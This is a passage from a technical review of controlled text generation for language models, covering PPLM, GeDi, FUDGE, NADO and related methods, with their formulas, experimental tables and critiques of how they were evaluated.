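The match percentages also depend partly on which texts were compared, because annotators saw two texts side by side and chose the better match, both or neither. PPLM's sentiment accuracy was 73.7% in the ablation but 61.1% in the comparison with weighted decoding, apparently for the same texts. Small differences between methods are therefore hard to interpret.

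CTRL, the much larger model trained with control codes, performed about as well as PPLM. It scored 50.0% against PPLM's 56.0% on the five topics for which it had a suitable code, and 76.7% against 70.0% on sentiment. PPLM did not need CTRL's compute-intensive training, but its results varied widely by topic, from 27.2% for military texts to 69.4% for political ones. Weighted decoding was weaker on average but did better than PPLM on legal texts (63.3% against 40.6%), perhaps because the legal word list contains so many distinctive words.

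### The toxicity experiment

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a linear classifier on comments from a Jigsaw competition and moved the activations against its gradient. They did not rerank the samples, so the experiment tests the gradients alone. Four volunteers judged whether each text was toxic.

Most of the prompts were adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings that an algorithm had optimized to make GPT-2 write racist text. For ten triggers with 50 continuations each, PPLM reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%, and the drop was statistically significant for every trigger. But triggers may be unusually easy to counter, because the algorithm had tuned them to an unmodified GPT-2 and even a random shift in the activations might have made them less effective. Dathathri and colleagues don't report testing this.

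The other prompts were single words naming ethnic groups, again with 50 continuations each:

| Prompt | Toxic before | Toxic with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Over all three prompts, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, which could also be chance. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that PPLM blocks this type of attack, but hardly any about how it affects ordinary prompts that mention a minority group. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also make text more toxic, by following the same gradient upward.

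### Training adapters on PPLM's output

PPLM needs several backward passes per token, which makes it too slow for live conversation. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) ran it only in advance, to create training data. Their base model was DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues.

"Plug-and-Play Conversational Models" (Madotto et al., 2020) used PPLM to generate DialoGPT replies with a given attribute, such as a positive tone or a focus on sport, and then trained an adapter on those replies. An adapter is a small module placed after each layer of the network that compresses the hidden state to fewer dimensions, expands it again and adds the result to the original. DialoGPT's weights stayed fixed, and each attribute added less than 1.5% to the number of parameters. With the trained adapter, DialoGPT can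 generate replies with that attribute without using the classifier or computing gradients.

The adapters outperformed PPLM, which had produced their training data. Averaged over six attributes, a separate classifier found the intended attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies, compared with 49.5% of PPLM's. The adapters' perplexity was also lower, at 41.6 against 45.9. In human comparisons, the adapters matched the attribute best, followed by PPLM, but annotators found no significant difference in how human the replies sounded. All methods in this comparison chose the best of ten replies, so reranking again contributed to the results.

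Some of the adapters' advantage may come from repeating the most obvious words. Their negative replies often contained "horrible", "terrible" or "worst", and their share of distinct words was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for PPLM. The classifier that guided PPLM found the attribute in 96.5% of the adapters' replies, but the separate classifier found it in only 70.0%, so the adapters had evidently learned some of the guiding classifier's errors along with the attribute.

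Madotto and colleagues report 0.123 seconds per token for the adapters and 148.5 for PPLM. The PPLM figure is puzzling, since Gehman and colleagues' timing of 14 seconds per short continuation implies less than a second per token. Adapters are clearly faster by either figure. But each new attribute requires generating data and training another adapter, so the method loses some of PPLM's plug-and-play convenience.

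### Other scores and other places to intervene

PPLM's update works with any score that has a usable gradient, and some later researchers replaced the attribute classifier with quite different models. *ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) uses the update to make GPT-2 describe images, with scores from CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches a picture. CLIP scores the sentence so far with each of the 512 most likely next tokens added. Five gradient updates to the stored keys and values then move GPT-2's predictions toward the tokens with the best scores, while a penalty keeps the predictions near the original ones. This method needs no soft token, because CLIP scores real candidate sentences and the gradient runs only through GPT-2.

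On CLIP's measure of how well captions match images, ZeroCap scored 0.87 and trained captioning systems scored at most 0.78. This comparison favors ZeroCap because CLIP also guided its writing. On BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with human captions, ZeroCap scored 2.6 and the trained systems scored between 32 and 41. Some of that gap reflects style, since the trained systems had learned from captions by the same group of annotators. *Cap4Video* (2023) used a video version of the method to write 30 captions per clip for a video search system, with a limit of 20 tokens to prevent long, repetitive sentences.

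*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) applied PPLM to BART, a model trained to reconstruct sentences, to produce test cases for other language systems. Without the gradient, BART returns almost the same sentence it was given. The gradient pushes it to change one property, such as the sentiment or whether the sentence mentions a place. The method shifts the last hidden state before the logits instead of the stored keys and values, and uses about 100 updates. One result placed a group of friends in Brisbane as intended, but began with the ungrammatical "Me have a group of lads".

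*FAST* (2022) also tested PPLM as a baseline on BART, and changed the keys and values that connect the output to the input text as well. The output tended to repeat itself, so the researchers added a strong repetition penalty. They did not use beam search because PPLM was already slow.

Wang and Sha (2024), in *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting*, attribute this repetition to changing the model's internal states at every token. They instead put a few extra vectors in front of the text and apply the gradient only to those vectors. An ordinary GPT-2 cannot use such changing vectors, so they also tune some of the model's weights with reinforcement learning, which gives up PPLM's main advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. They report more fluent text than PPLM's, but their version of perplexity measures how closely the steered model agrees with the top prediction of an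 unsteered GPT model, which tests similarity to such a model more than writing quality.

### Predicting the final reward

PPLM's experiments used a small model and simple attributes, and *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) notes that this was typical of controlled generation at the time. More recent gradient methods work with chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and are meant to produce responses that people prefer overall.

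*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control, which addresses PPLM's one-token lookahead by replacing the attribute classifier with a value function. This small network estimates from the current hidden state how good the finished response will be. During training, a separate reward model scores complete responses. The value function learns to predict that score at the last token and, at every earlier token, to match its own estimate for the next one, so information about the final score spreads back to the first tokens.

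At generation time, RE-Control shifts the hidden state along the gradient of this estimate. The value function takes the hidden state directly as input, so the gradient passes through only two or three small layers, which makes many updates practical. Kong and colleagues limit the size and number of updates to protect fluency.

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) trains the value function on pairs of responses as well, so that it learns to score the response people preferred above the one they rejected. It uses 100 updates per token. Average reward was highest with a step size of 0.5, and larger steps or more updates lowered it.

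In one test, they used 1,000 prompts from a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behavior. Three language models judged how often each method's response was better than the one people had preferred in the original data. Best-of-N is reranking with a reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes the model's weights on the preference data:

| Method | Judge: Llama 3.3 | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Judge: GPT-5.1 |
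|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| RE-Control | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 78.7% | 75.8% |

Pref-CTRL beat reranking by 5.4 percentage points according to the DeepSeek judge, but by 0.4 and 1.5 according to the other two. With 1,000 prompts, those last two differences could be due to chance. Reranking thus remains a strong competitor to gradient methods when the base model already produces many good responses, much as it was for sentiment in 2019.

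## GeDi: classifying every possible next token with a small language model

PPLM relies on gradients because applying Bayes' rule directly to every possible next token would take too much computation. An ordinary attribute classifier takes one text and returns one probability, so a decoder would have to append each candidate token to the prefix and run the classifier on each result. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes 50,257 runs per step, or about a million for a 20-token continuation.

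Krause and colleagues avoid this problem with GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", which uses a small class-conditional language model as a guide. For each new token, the guide runs once under each of two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", giving two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule then turns each pair into a classification. The 20-token continuation therefore takes 40 runs of the guide instead of a million runs of a classifier. The guide had 345 million parameters and the base model, GPT2-XL, had 1.5 billion, so guidance added only about 60% to the generation time.

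### A language model as a classifier

Krause and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" A class-conditional model predicts it with an average loss (negative log-probability) of 2.4 per token under the positive label and 2.9 under the negative label. Over eight tokens the difference adds up to 4, so the sentence is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under the positive label. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 98% chance that the sentence is positive.

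This kind of classifier also works on unfinished text. Because the guide learns how texts of each class begin, it can estimate from half a sentence how often texts that begin that way are positive. However, the estimate applies to texts like those in the guide's training data, such as film reviews, and not to the texts that the base model would go on to write.

GeDi modifies Bayes' rule to allow for length. For a wanted label c and an unwanted label c̄, the probability that a text of t tokens belongs to class c is

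P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) · P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(α/t) / [ P(c) · P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(α/t) + P(c̄) · P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)^(α/t) ]

In this posterior, P(c) and P(c̄) are the priors, the probabilities of the two labels before the guide processes any text, and α is a scale that the guide learns in training. Dividing by t replaces the total evidence with the average per token. Without this, the posterior for a long text would usually be close to 0 or 1. An 80-token text with the same loss difference per token as the eight-token sentence would be e⁴⁰ times as probable under the positive label as under the negative one, and no single next token could noticeably change the posterior. With length normalisation and α = 1, the posterior is 0.62 for both texts.

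### Choosing the next token

GeDi computes this posterior for the prefix plus each candidate token, then combines it with the base model's prediction:

P(xₜ | prefix, c) ∝ P_LM(xₜ | prefix) · P(c | xₜ, prefix)^ω

P_LM is the base model's probability and ω is the control strength. The formula would be Bayes' rule if ω were 1 and the posterior were unmodified, but Krause and colleagues usually set ω to 30.

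Suppose that a guide trained on film reviews is predicting the first token of a text, with equal priors and α = 1:

| Token | Probability under "positive" | Probability under "negative" | Posterior | Weight at ω = 30, relative to "great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1 |
| cinematic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | about 1/190,000 |
| awful | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 | about 1/200,000,000,000,000 |

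"Cinematic" is the most probable of the three words under the positive label, so text sampled directly from the guide would soon turn into a film review. But the word is equally probable under the negative label, so its posterior is 0.5, as for any neutral word. Neutral words keep the relative probabilities the base model gave them, so GeDi does not steer the text towards film reviews.

The last column of the table shows how far ω = 30 departs from Bayes' rule. "Great" has 1.5 times the posterior of "cinematic", and raising that ratio to the 30th power gives about 190,000. Even if the base model considered "cinematic" a thousand times as probable, GeDi would make "great" about 190 times as probable as "cinematic". Under Bayes' rule, where ω = 1, "cinematic" would still be far more probable.

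The steering effect weakens as the text grows, because each new token is a smaller part of the average. Suppose the first 49 tokens fit both labels equally well, and the guide again assigns "great" three times as much probability under the positive label as under the negative one. With α = 1, the posterior is 0.505 for "great" and 0.5 for a neutral word, and raising their ratio to the thirtieth power gives only about 1.4. That is close to the factor of 1.5 from plain Bayes' rule without length normalisation. A learned α above 1 would slow this decline, but even so, a large ω looks less extreme in the middle of a text than at its start.

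GeDi also filters the candidates before choosing one. It ranks them by posterior and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under the weighted rule reaches a minimum, ρ. It also keeps every token whose posterior is above a threshold, τ, because such a token very probably leads to the right class. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero. The filter resembles nucleus sampling, except that it ranks tokens by how well they fit the attribute. Because the ranking doesn't depend on how far apart the posteriors are, the filter still removes the worst candidates late in a text, when the weights have become nearly equal.

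Neither the exponent nor the filter follows from probability theory. Krause and colleagues report that the combination worked well in practice and suggest that many other rules could use the same posteriors.

### The training loss

A class-conditional model such as CTRL learns only to predict each text given its correct label. This training does not penalize the model for predicting a positive review equally well under the negative label. Most words in a review fit either label, so the model can reach a low loss while making little use of the label, and it then classifies texts poorly.

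Krause and colleagues therefore train the guide with a mixture of two losses:

loss = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

L_g is the usual generative loss, the average loss per token under the correct label. L_d is a discriminative loss, the negative log of the posterior that the guide assigns to the correct label. For the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!", L_g is 2.4. With α = 1 the posterior is 0.62, so L_d is 0.47, and at λ = 0.6 the mixed loss is 1.63. Training can now reduce the loss by making the sentence less probable under the negative label. If the loss per token under that label rose from 2.9 to 4.6, the posterior would reach 0.90 and L_d would fall to 0.11, while L_g would stay the same.

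The generative part of the loss is still needed because GeDi uses the guide's predictions for the whole vocabulary at every step, and the discriminative loss alone would not keep those predictions realistic. Krause and colleagues used λ = 0.6 for sentiment and toxicity and λ = 0.8 for topics, and compared these guides with purely generative ones (λ = 1).

### Sentiment in book text

The human ratings come from the 2020 preprint; Krause and colleagues published the final version in November 2021. To test whether the film-review flavour really cancels, Krause and colleagues trained guides on IMDb film reviews and had GPT2-XL continue the openings of 50 book chapters. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, rated how positive and how book-like each text was on scales from 1 to 5. They also marked texts that resembled film reviews or Amazon reviews. Where a cell in this table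 has two figures, they are for positive and negative steering:

| Method | Positivity | Book-likeness | Resembles a film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% |
| GeDi, λ = 0.6 | 3.65 / 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% |
| GeDi, λ = 1 | 3.85 / 1.85 | 4.11 / 3.62 | 2% / 16% |
| PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% |
| Guide alone, λ = 0.6 | 3.36 / 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% |
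| Guide alone, λ = 1 | 3.13 / 2.50 | 2.86 / 2.84 | 55% / 63% |
| CTRL | 2.86 / 2.90 | 3.81 / 3.64 | 10% / 4% |

More than half of the texts the guides wrote on their own resembled film reviews. When the same guides steered GPT2-XL, they shifted its tone more than they had shifted the tone of their own texts, and the positively steered texts were as book-like as unsteered ones. Since the guides were identical in both conditions, this is strong evidence that contrasting the labels helps. CTRL's two labels produced no real difference in tone, and about 30% of its texts resembled Amazon reviews, the source of its sentiment labels.

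GeDi's advantage over PPLM was clearer for negative text than for positive text. Each method received only two ratings for each of 50 prompts, so the difference for positive text (3.65 versus 3.53) could easily be chance. The larger difference for negative text (1.98 versus 2.62) probably isn't.

However, the cancellation was incomplete, and 16% of GeDi's texts resembled film reviews with negative steering and λ = 1. A film word cancels only if it is equally common in good and bad reviews. If people who dislike a film write more about its acting, for example, the guide will score "acting" as negative and make it more likely even in stories unrelated to films.

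The mixed loss was meant to improve control, but in the ratings, the purely generative guide gave stronger control over sentiment in both directions. Text produced with the mixed-loss guide was rated more book-like, especially for negative text. The mixed loss did give stronger control when the guides generated text on their own.

### Toxicity

For detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained guides on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw competition. For prompts, they used the openings of toxic Jigsaw comments held out from training. A separate classifier selected openings whose toxicity was uncertain, because these were likely to provoke an aggressive continuation without being openly abusive.

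Annotators rated 100 texts per method for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4:

| Method | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, λ = 0.6 | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GeDi, λ = 1 | 1.13 | 3.25 |

The lowest possible score is 1, so GeDi removed roughly 60 to 70% of the measurable toxicity. Both reductions were statistically significant, and neither guide lowered the quality rating. The improvement in quality at λ = 0.6 was borderline significant (p = 0.05). As in the sentiment test, the purely generative guide had a slightly stronger effect on the attribute and the guide trained with the mixed loss produced better text, but the 0.04 gap in toxicity is too small to mean much.

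The test favored GeDi in one respect, because the prompts and the guide's training data came from the same kind of online discussion. It also did not measure whether a continuation fit its prompt. After "You should just kill", GPT-2's most probable next word was "yourself". GeDi continued with "this one" instead, and the text went on to discuss spreadsheets and college football rosters. A rater would rightly call this non-toxic, although GeDi avoided the abuse by changing the subject.

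Krause and colleagues also showed that a guide for positive sentiment can remove hostile content. In one example, plain GPT-2 presented a Saudi Arabian airline passenger as a suspected terrorist, while the guided version wrote about a friendly exchange and family visits. They give three examples, all apparently hand-picked, so it is unclear how often this works.

### Topics, including ones outside the training data

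Sentiment has two labels, but there are many possible topics, and running the guide once for each would soon take too much computation. GeDi therefore treats every topic as a yes-or-no question. The guide trains on news articles, each with a topic name in front of it and the label "true" if the name fits the article or "false" if it doesn't. To write about sport, GeDi puts "sports" in front of the prompt and contrasts the guide's predictions under the two labels. This takes two runs of the guide per step, however many topics there are.

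Krause and colleagues trained guides on half of AG News, a collection of articles in four categories, and then had GPT2-XL continue the openings of other news stories. Many of these openings did not suit the topic that GeDi had to produce. Annotators rated 100 texts per topic for relevance, from 1 to 5, and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4:

| Topic | Relevance, GPT2-XL | Relevance, GeDi | Quality, GPT2-XL | Quality, GeDi |
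|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 | 4.41 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Science and technology | 1.97 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Sports | 1.31 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| World | 2.75 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 3.39 |

Relevance rose for every topic, from 2.0 to 3.9 on average, while quality fell by 0.1. Business had the largest loss of quality, but also the highest relevance with GeDi. The mixed loss improved topic control. A classifier trained on the other half of AG News found the intended topic in 74% of texts when the guide was trained with λ = 0.8, but in only 61% when its training was purely generative. The mixed loss may have mattered more for topics than for sentiment because of the yes-or-no format. The guide has to learn that "true" and "false" depend on whether the topic name matches the article, and a model can predict most of an article well without learning this.

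The format also lets a user put any word in front of the prompt. A guide trained on only the four news categories could steer GPT-2 toward "space", "history", "education", "cars" or "climate". From the opening "In a shocking finding", the word "climate" led to a report about the oceans becoming more acidic. Krause and colleagues credit the word vectors that the guide inherited from GPT-2 with making this possible. These place related words close together, so the guide can estimate whether a text matches a topic that never appeared in its training labels.

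Steering toward new topics worked well only for short prompts that did not already suggest another topic. Krause and colleagues tried only topic words that form a single token, as all the training topics did. They gave sample texts rather than ratings, which show that such steering is possible but not how reliable it is. CTRL was trained with far more codes but handled unseen ones poorly.

### High control strength and grammar

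Later researchers found a larger loss of fluency than these ratings suggest. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that once the control strength passes a critical value, fluency drops rapidly until the text is unusable. They call this attribute collapse and trace it to how the posterior treats ordinary grammatical words.

Their example is positive text that begins "The painting". Suppose the guide gives "good" a probability of 0.1 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, while "of" has 0.03 and 0.05. The posteriors are then 0.909 and 0.375. At ω = 30, the weighting multiplies the odds of "good" over "of" by about 340 billion, enough to produce "The painting good". "Of" expresses no sentiment and is penalized only because the guide gives it a somewhat higher probability in negative text.

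Much smaller differences between the labels also matter. If a neutral word has a probability of 0.10 under the desired label and 0.11 under the other, its posterior is 0.476 instead of 0.5, and at ω = 30 it loses about three-quarters of its weight at the first token. A large exponent therefore amplifies the guide's small errors as well as its useful distinctions.

Zhong and colleagues reduce the imbalance by replacing each of the guide's probabilities p with −1/ln(p) before applying Bayes' rule. This preserves the order of the tokens but shrinks the differences between them. In the example, the posterior becomes 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", and at ω = 30 the factor favoring "good" falls to about 65,000. That factor is still large, but a base model can now outweigh it if it assigns "good" a very low probability at this point. DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, instead combines the models'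 predictions directly, without the classification step.

Zhong and colleagues tested sentiment control with GPT-2 Medium as the base model. A separate classifier found the intended sentiment in 94.2% of GeDi's texts, 69.1% of PPLM's and 96.8% of Air-Decoding's, the highest in the test. But three annotators rated the fluency of GeDi's texts at 2.60 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for PPLM and 3.96 for Air-Decoding. When the target was a topic, GeDi's fluency rating was 2.42.

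The difference from the earlier human ratings may come partly from how each study chose tokens. Zhong and colleagues sampled from the 200 most probable tokens for nearly all methods. Krause and colleagues took the single best token at each step, with a penalty on repetition, and used a larger base model. Sampling gives more chances to pick a word that fits the attribute but not the sentence. Zhong and colleagues were also comparing GeDi with their own method, but the gap in fluency is too large to dismiss for that reason.

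Lorandi and Belz (2026), who were not promoting a rival method, found a similar pattern in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts, using each system's original settings, and averaged the results of three classifiers to reduce the influence of any one. GeDi produced the intended sentiment in 91.2% of texts and the intended topic in 84.0%, close to the best results of 92.6% and 84.3%, respectively. PPLM reached 73.8% on sentiment.

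GeDi's sentiment texts had a perplexity of 98.9, compared with 29.9 for PPLM's. Greater variety may explain some of the gap, since 62.8% of GeDi's word pairs were distinct, compared with 32.7% of PPLM's. But GeDi also ranked near the bottom on SLOR, a fluency measure that corrects for rare words, so unusual vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of it.

GeDi's success rate on sentiment depended on the classifier used to measure it, with one giving 97.6% and another 81.0%. Control was almost perfect for negative text but weaker for positive text. On topics, GeDi did far better than Llama 2 70B Chat, a much larger model that Lorandi and Belz steered with written instructions. The chat model reached at most 55.6%. GeDi had an advantage in this comparison because its guide and all three topic classifiers learned their categories from AG News, while the chat model had only the topic names and,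 in some runs, two examples.

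## FUDGE and NADO: predicting whether the finished text will have the attribute

GeDi's guide scores an unfinished text by how well it matches texts like those the guide was trained on, such as film reviews. Exact conditioning instead requires the probability that the base model, continuing from this point, will finish with a text that has the attribute. FUDGE (2021) and NADO (2022) train a small network to predict this probability. TRACE (2025) computes it from a simplified copy of the base model.

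### Why the prediction must be about the finished text

For an attribute a and a candidate token xᵢ, the token-by-token form of Bayes' rule, with its denominator written out, is

P(xᵢ | prefix, a) = P(xᵢ | prefix) · P(a | prefix, xᵢ) / P(a | prefix)

Here a is a property of the complete text. If the decoder had perfect values for P(a | prefix, xᵢ), sampling one token at a time would draw texts exactly from P(x|a). When the formula is multiplied over all the tokens of a text, the numerator P(a | prefix, xᵢ) at each step cancels the equal denominator at the next step. This leaves P(x) · P(a|x) / P(a), which is P(x|a).

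Suppose a text has only two tokens, and the first is either A or B:

| First token | Base probability | Chance that the text ends well | Product | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.158 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.842 |

The products sum to 0.38, the share of the base model's texts that end well, and dividing by 0.38 gives the last column.

Now suppose the classifier scores only the text so far. Neither A nor B is objectionable by itself, so both get the same score and keep their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Even if the classifier works perfectly at the second token, so that every text ends well, 60% of the texts begin with A instead of 15.8%. The texts that begin with A are also likely to be less fluent, because the base model ends well after A only one time in ten. If the decoder samples from a few top candidates, they may not include a good ending.

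### How FUDGE learns the prediction

FUDGE stands for Future Discriminators for Generation. Yang and Klein turn every prefix of a labelled text into a training example that carries the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of ten tokens becomes ten examples labelled "formal", the first of which is one token long. If 40 of 100 training sentences that begin with "I" are formal, the classifier minimizes its loss on the prefix "I" by predicting "formal" with probability 0.4.

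*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language. It notes that off-the-shelf classifiers can't be used because FUDGE needs predictions of whether the finished text will have the attribute.

The prediction is also less accurate when the training texts differ from what the base model writes. If people write formal sentences after "I" 40% of the time but the base model does so 10% of the time, a predictor trained on human text will give 0.4 when the correct value is 0.1. For their poetry and topic experiments, Yang and Klein avoided this problem by training on 10 million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 Medium. For translation, they trained on sentences written by people.

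At each step, FUDGE runs the classifier on the base model's 200 most probable tokens and ignores the rest. The classifiers are small recurrent networks, so this takes little time. The cut-off seems to reduce control only slightly. In the topic experiment, the success score was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

FUDGE combines several attributes by adding the log-probabilities from separate classifiers to the base model's. This is correct if the attributes are independent given the prefix. If they are not, FUDGE counts the same evidence twice. Suppose two attributes always occur together, and their probability is 0.6 after one candidate token and 0.3 after another. The first token should gain a factor of 2 over the second, but adding the log-probabilities gives it a factor of 4.

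FUDGE normally uses the classifier's probability unchanged, whereas GeDi raises it to the power of 30. Yang and Klein note that a user could easily strengthen control by multiplying the classifier's output by a constant, but they chose not to because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

### Couplets, topics and formal translations

In the hardest of the three experiments, Yang and Klein gave each method the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. The second line had to have ten syllables in iambic meter (alternating unstressed and stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. A program checked all three requirements.

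FUDGE used one classifier for each requirement. The classifiers for rhyme and sentence ending also received the number of syllables left in the line. The training data contained almost no correct couplets but many examples of each property separately, so training separate classifiers made far better use of it. For example, if three independent properties each occur in 5% of texts, all three occur together in only 1 text in 8,000.

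| Method | Success | Grammaticality score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |

One successful line shows the benefit of looking ahead. The line had to rhyme with "fear", and after seven syllables FUDGE wrote "pretty" before "clear", so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable rather than the eighth.

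Shakespeare's lines scored 0.45, but only because the checker rejects loose rhymes and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary. PPLM's score of zero is also a poor measure of gradient steering in general, because its meter and rhyme classifiers were very inaccurate. Yang and Klein suspect that the base model's last hidden layer, which these classifiers use as input, does not contain information about meter and rhyme in an accessible form.

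For topics, they used the seven word lists from the PPLM experiments. The classifier takes a prefix and a word, and predicts whether the word will appear later in the text. A text about space needs only a few of the listed words, so FUDGE aims for a random selection of λ words from a list of N. On average, this adds

(λ/N) · Σ log P(word appears later | prefix)

to each candidate's score, where the sum runs over the whole list. Yang and Klein chose λ = 4 using a separate list of fantasy words. One text about space mentioned "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The word "ship" was not on the list, but it made the listed word "Earth" more likely to follow.

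The success score counts the distinct words in a text that appear on a second list, made up of the words most closely related to those on the first. This avoids rewarding a method for simply repeating the words on the first list. FUDGE's texts contained an average of 0.59 words from the second list, compared with 0.48 for PPLM, 0.28 for a fine-tuned model and 0.22 for plain GPT-2. FUDGE's lead over PPLM was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

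FUDGE's advantage was clearer in the human ratings. In direct comparisons, annotators judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic, and rated their fluency about equally (4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM, out of 5). Neither method used reranking. Generating all 420 texts took FUDGE 15 minutes and PPLM a few hours.

In this experiment λ sets the control strength. Raising it from 4 to 8 increased the success score from 0.59 to 0.76 but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

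The third experiment translated informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. The BLEU score, measured against human translations, rose from 16.98 to 17.96, and a separate classifier's average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51. These gains are modest, and many of the changes only corrected capitals or punctuation. Translating first and then rewriting the result with a style-transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87, because the rewritten sentences often lost the original meaning.

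None of these experiments isolates the benefit of predicting the finished text's attributes. In the topic test, for example, the simple weighted decoder looked only one token ahead, but it also differed from FUDGE by giving listed words a fixed bonus. A stricter test would compare two copies of the same classifier, one trained on the finished text's label and the other on a label for the text so far.

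### Where the predictor fails

FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, since the predictions are approximate and the only suitable token may be outside the top 200. Most of the failed couplets missed the rhyme or did not end a sentence after ten syllables. Some ended with excess punctuation, as in "and for love's,.... I,."

This weakness is clearest when the requirements are strict. In the CommonGen test, a model has to write an everyday sentence using every word from a short list. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that FUDGE succeeds 47.0% of the time.

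Rare attributes are difficult for a different reason. Only the ratio between the candidates' scores affects the choice of token, so a tiny absolute error can remove all control. If the true chances are 0.001 after one token and 0.002 after another, the second token's probability should double relative to the first's. A classifier that predicts 0.002 for both is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it has no effect on the choice between them. It also has few positive examples to learn the difference from.

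### NADO: turning a judge of whole texts into token-level guidance

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) starts with an "oracle", a function C that returns 1 if a complete text is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The oracle can be a simple program that checks for required words, or a classifier with a yes-or-no output. Given the oracle, NADO needs no labelled texts, because it samples texts from the base model and uses the oracle to label them.

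Let R(prefix) be the probability that the base model's continuation of a prefix will satisfy the oracle. The ideal steered model q gives unacceptable texts a probability of zero and otherwise stays as close as possible to the base model p. Meng and colleagues show that the solution is

q(text) = p(text) · C(text) / R(start)

where R(start) is the probability of success before the model has written anything. For a single token, this becomes

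q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · R(prefix and token) / R(prefix)

In the two-token example, R is 0.38 at the start, 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B, so the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.38 = 0.158, as before. With perfect predictions, NADO and FUDGE would generate from the same distribution, but they train the predictor differently.

"As close as possible" means that q has the smallest KL divergence from p, which is −ln R(start), or about 0.97 in the example. (Meng and colleagues write the divergence with p and q in the opposite order, but that version is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to a text that p can produce.) The same approach can also meet a softer target, such as making 80% of the texts about sport.

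NADO trains the network that estimates R much as FUDGE trains its classifier, labeling every prefix of a sampled text with the oracle's output for the whole text. The network outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary at once, so NADO does not have to limit scoring to 200 candidates. Generation takes at most about twice as long as with the base model alone.

### The consistency condition

True success probabilities have to agree from one step to the next. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after it:

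R(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) · R(prefix and token)

In the example, if a network predicts 0.1 and 0.8 for the two tokens, their weighted average is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, so a prediction of 0.5 for the start is inconsistent. Meng and colleagues add a regularization term to the training loss that penalizes this inconsistency, using the KL divergence between the two estimates.

They justify the term with two bounds. If every prediction is within a factor δ of the true value and the text has L tokens, the KL divergence between the ideal steered model and the actual one is below (2L + 2) · ln δ. If the predictions are also perfectly consistent, the bound drops to 2 · ln δ. For 20 tokens and predictions within 10% of the truth (δ = 1.1), the bounds are 4.0 and 0.19.

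The second bound does not depend on length, because the errors at intermediate steps cancel just as the true probabilities do. But these are worst-case limits, and training only pushes the network towards consistency. On CommonGen, the network learned to include the required words with or without the regularization term, which mainly kept sentence quality from declining during long training.

### NADO's results

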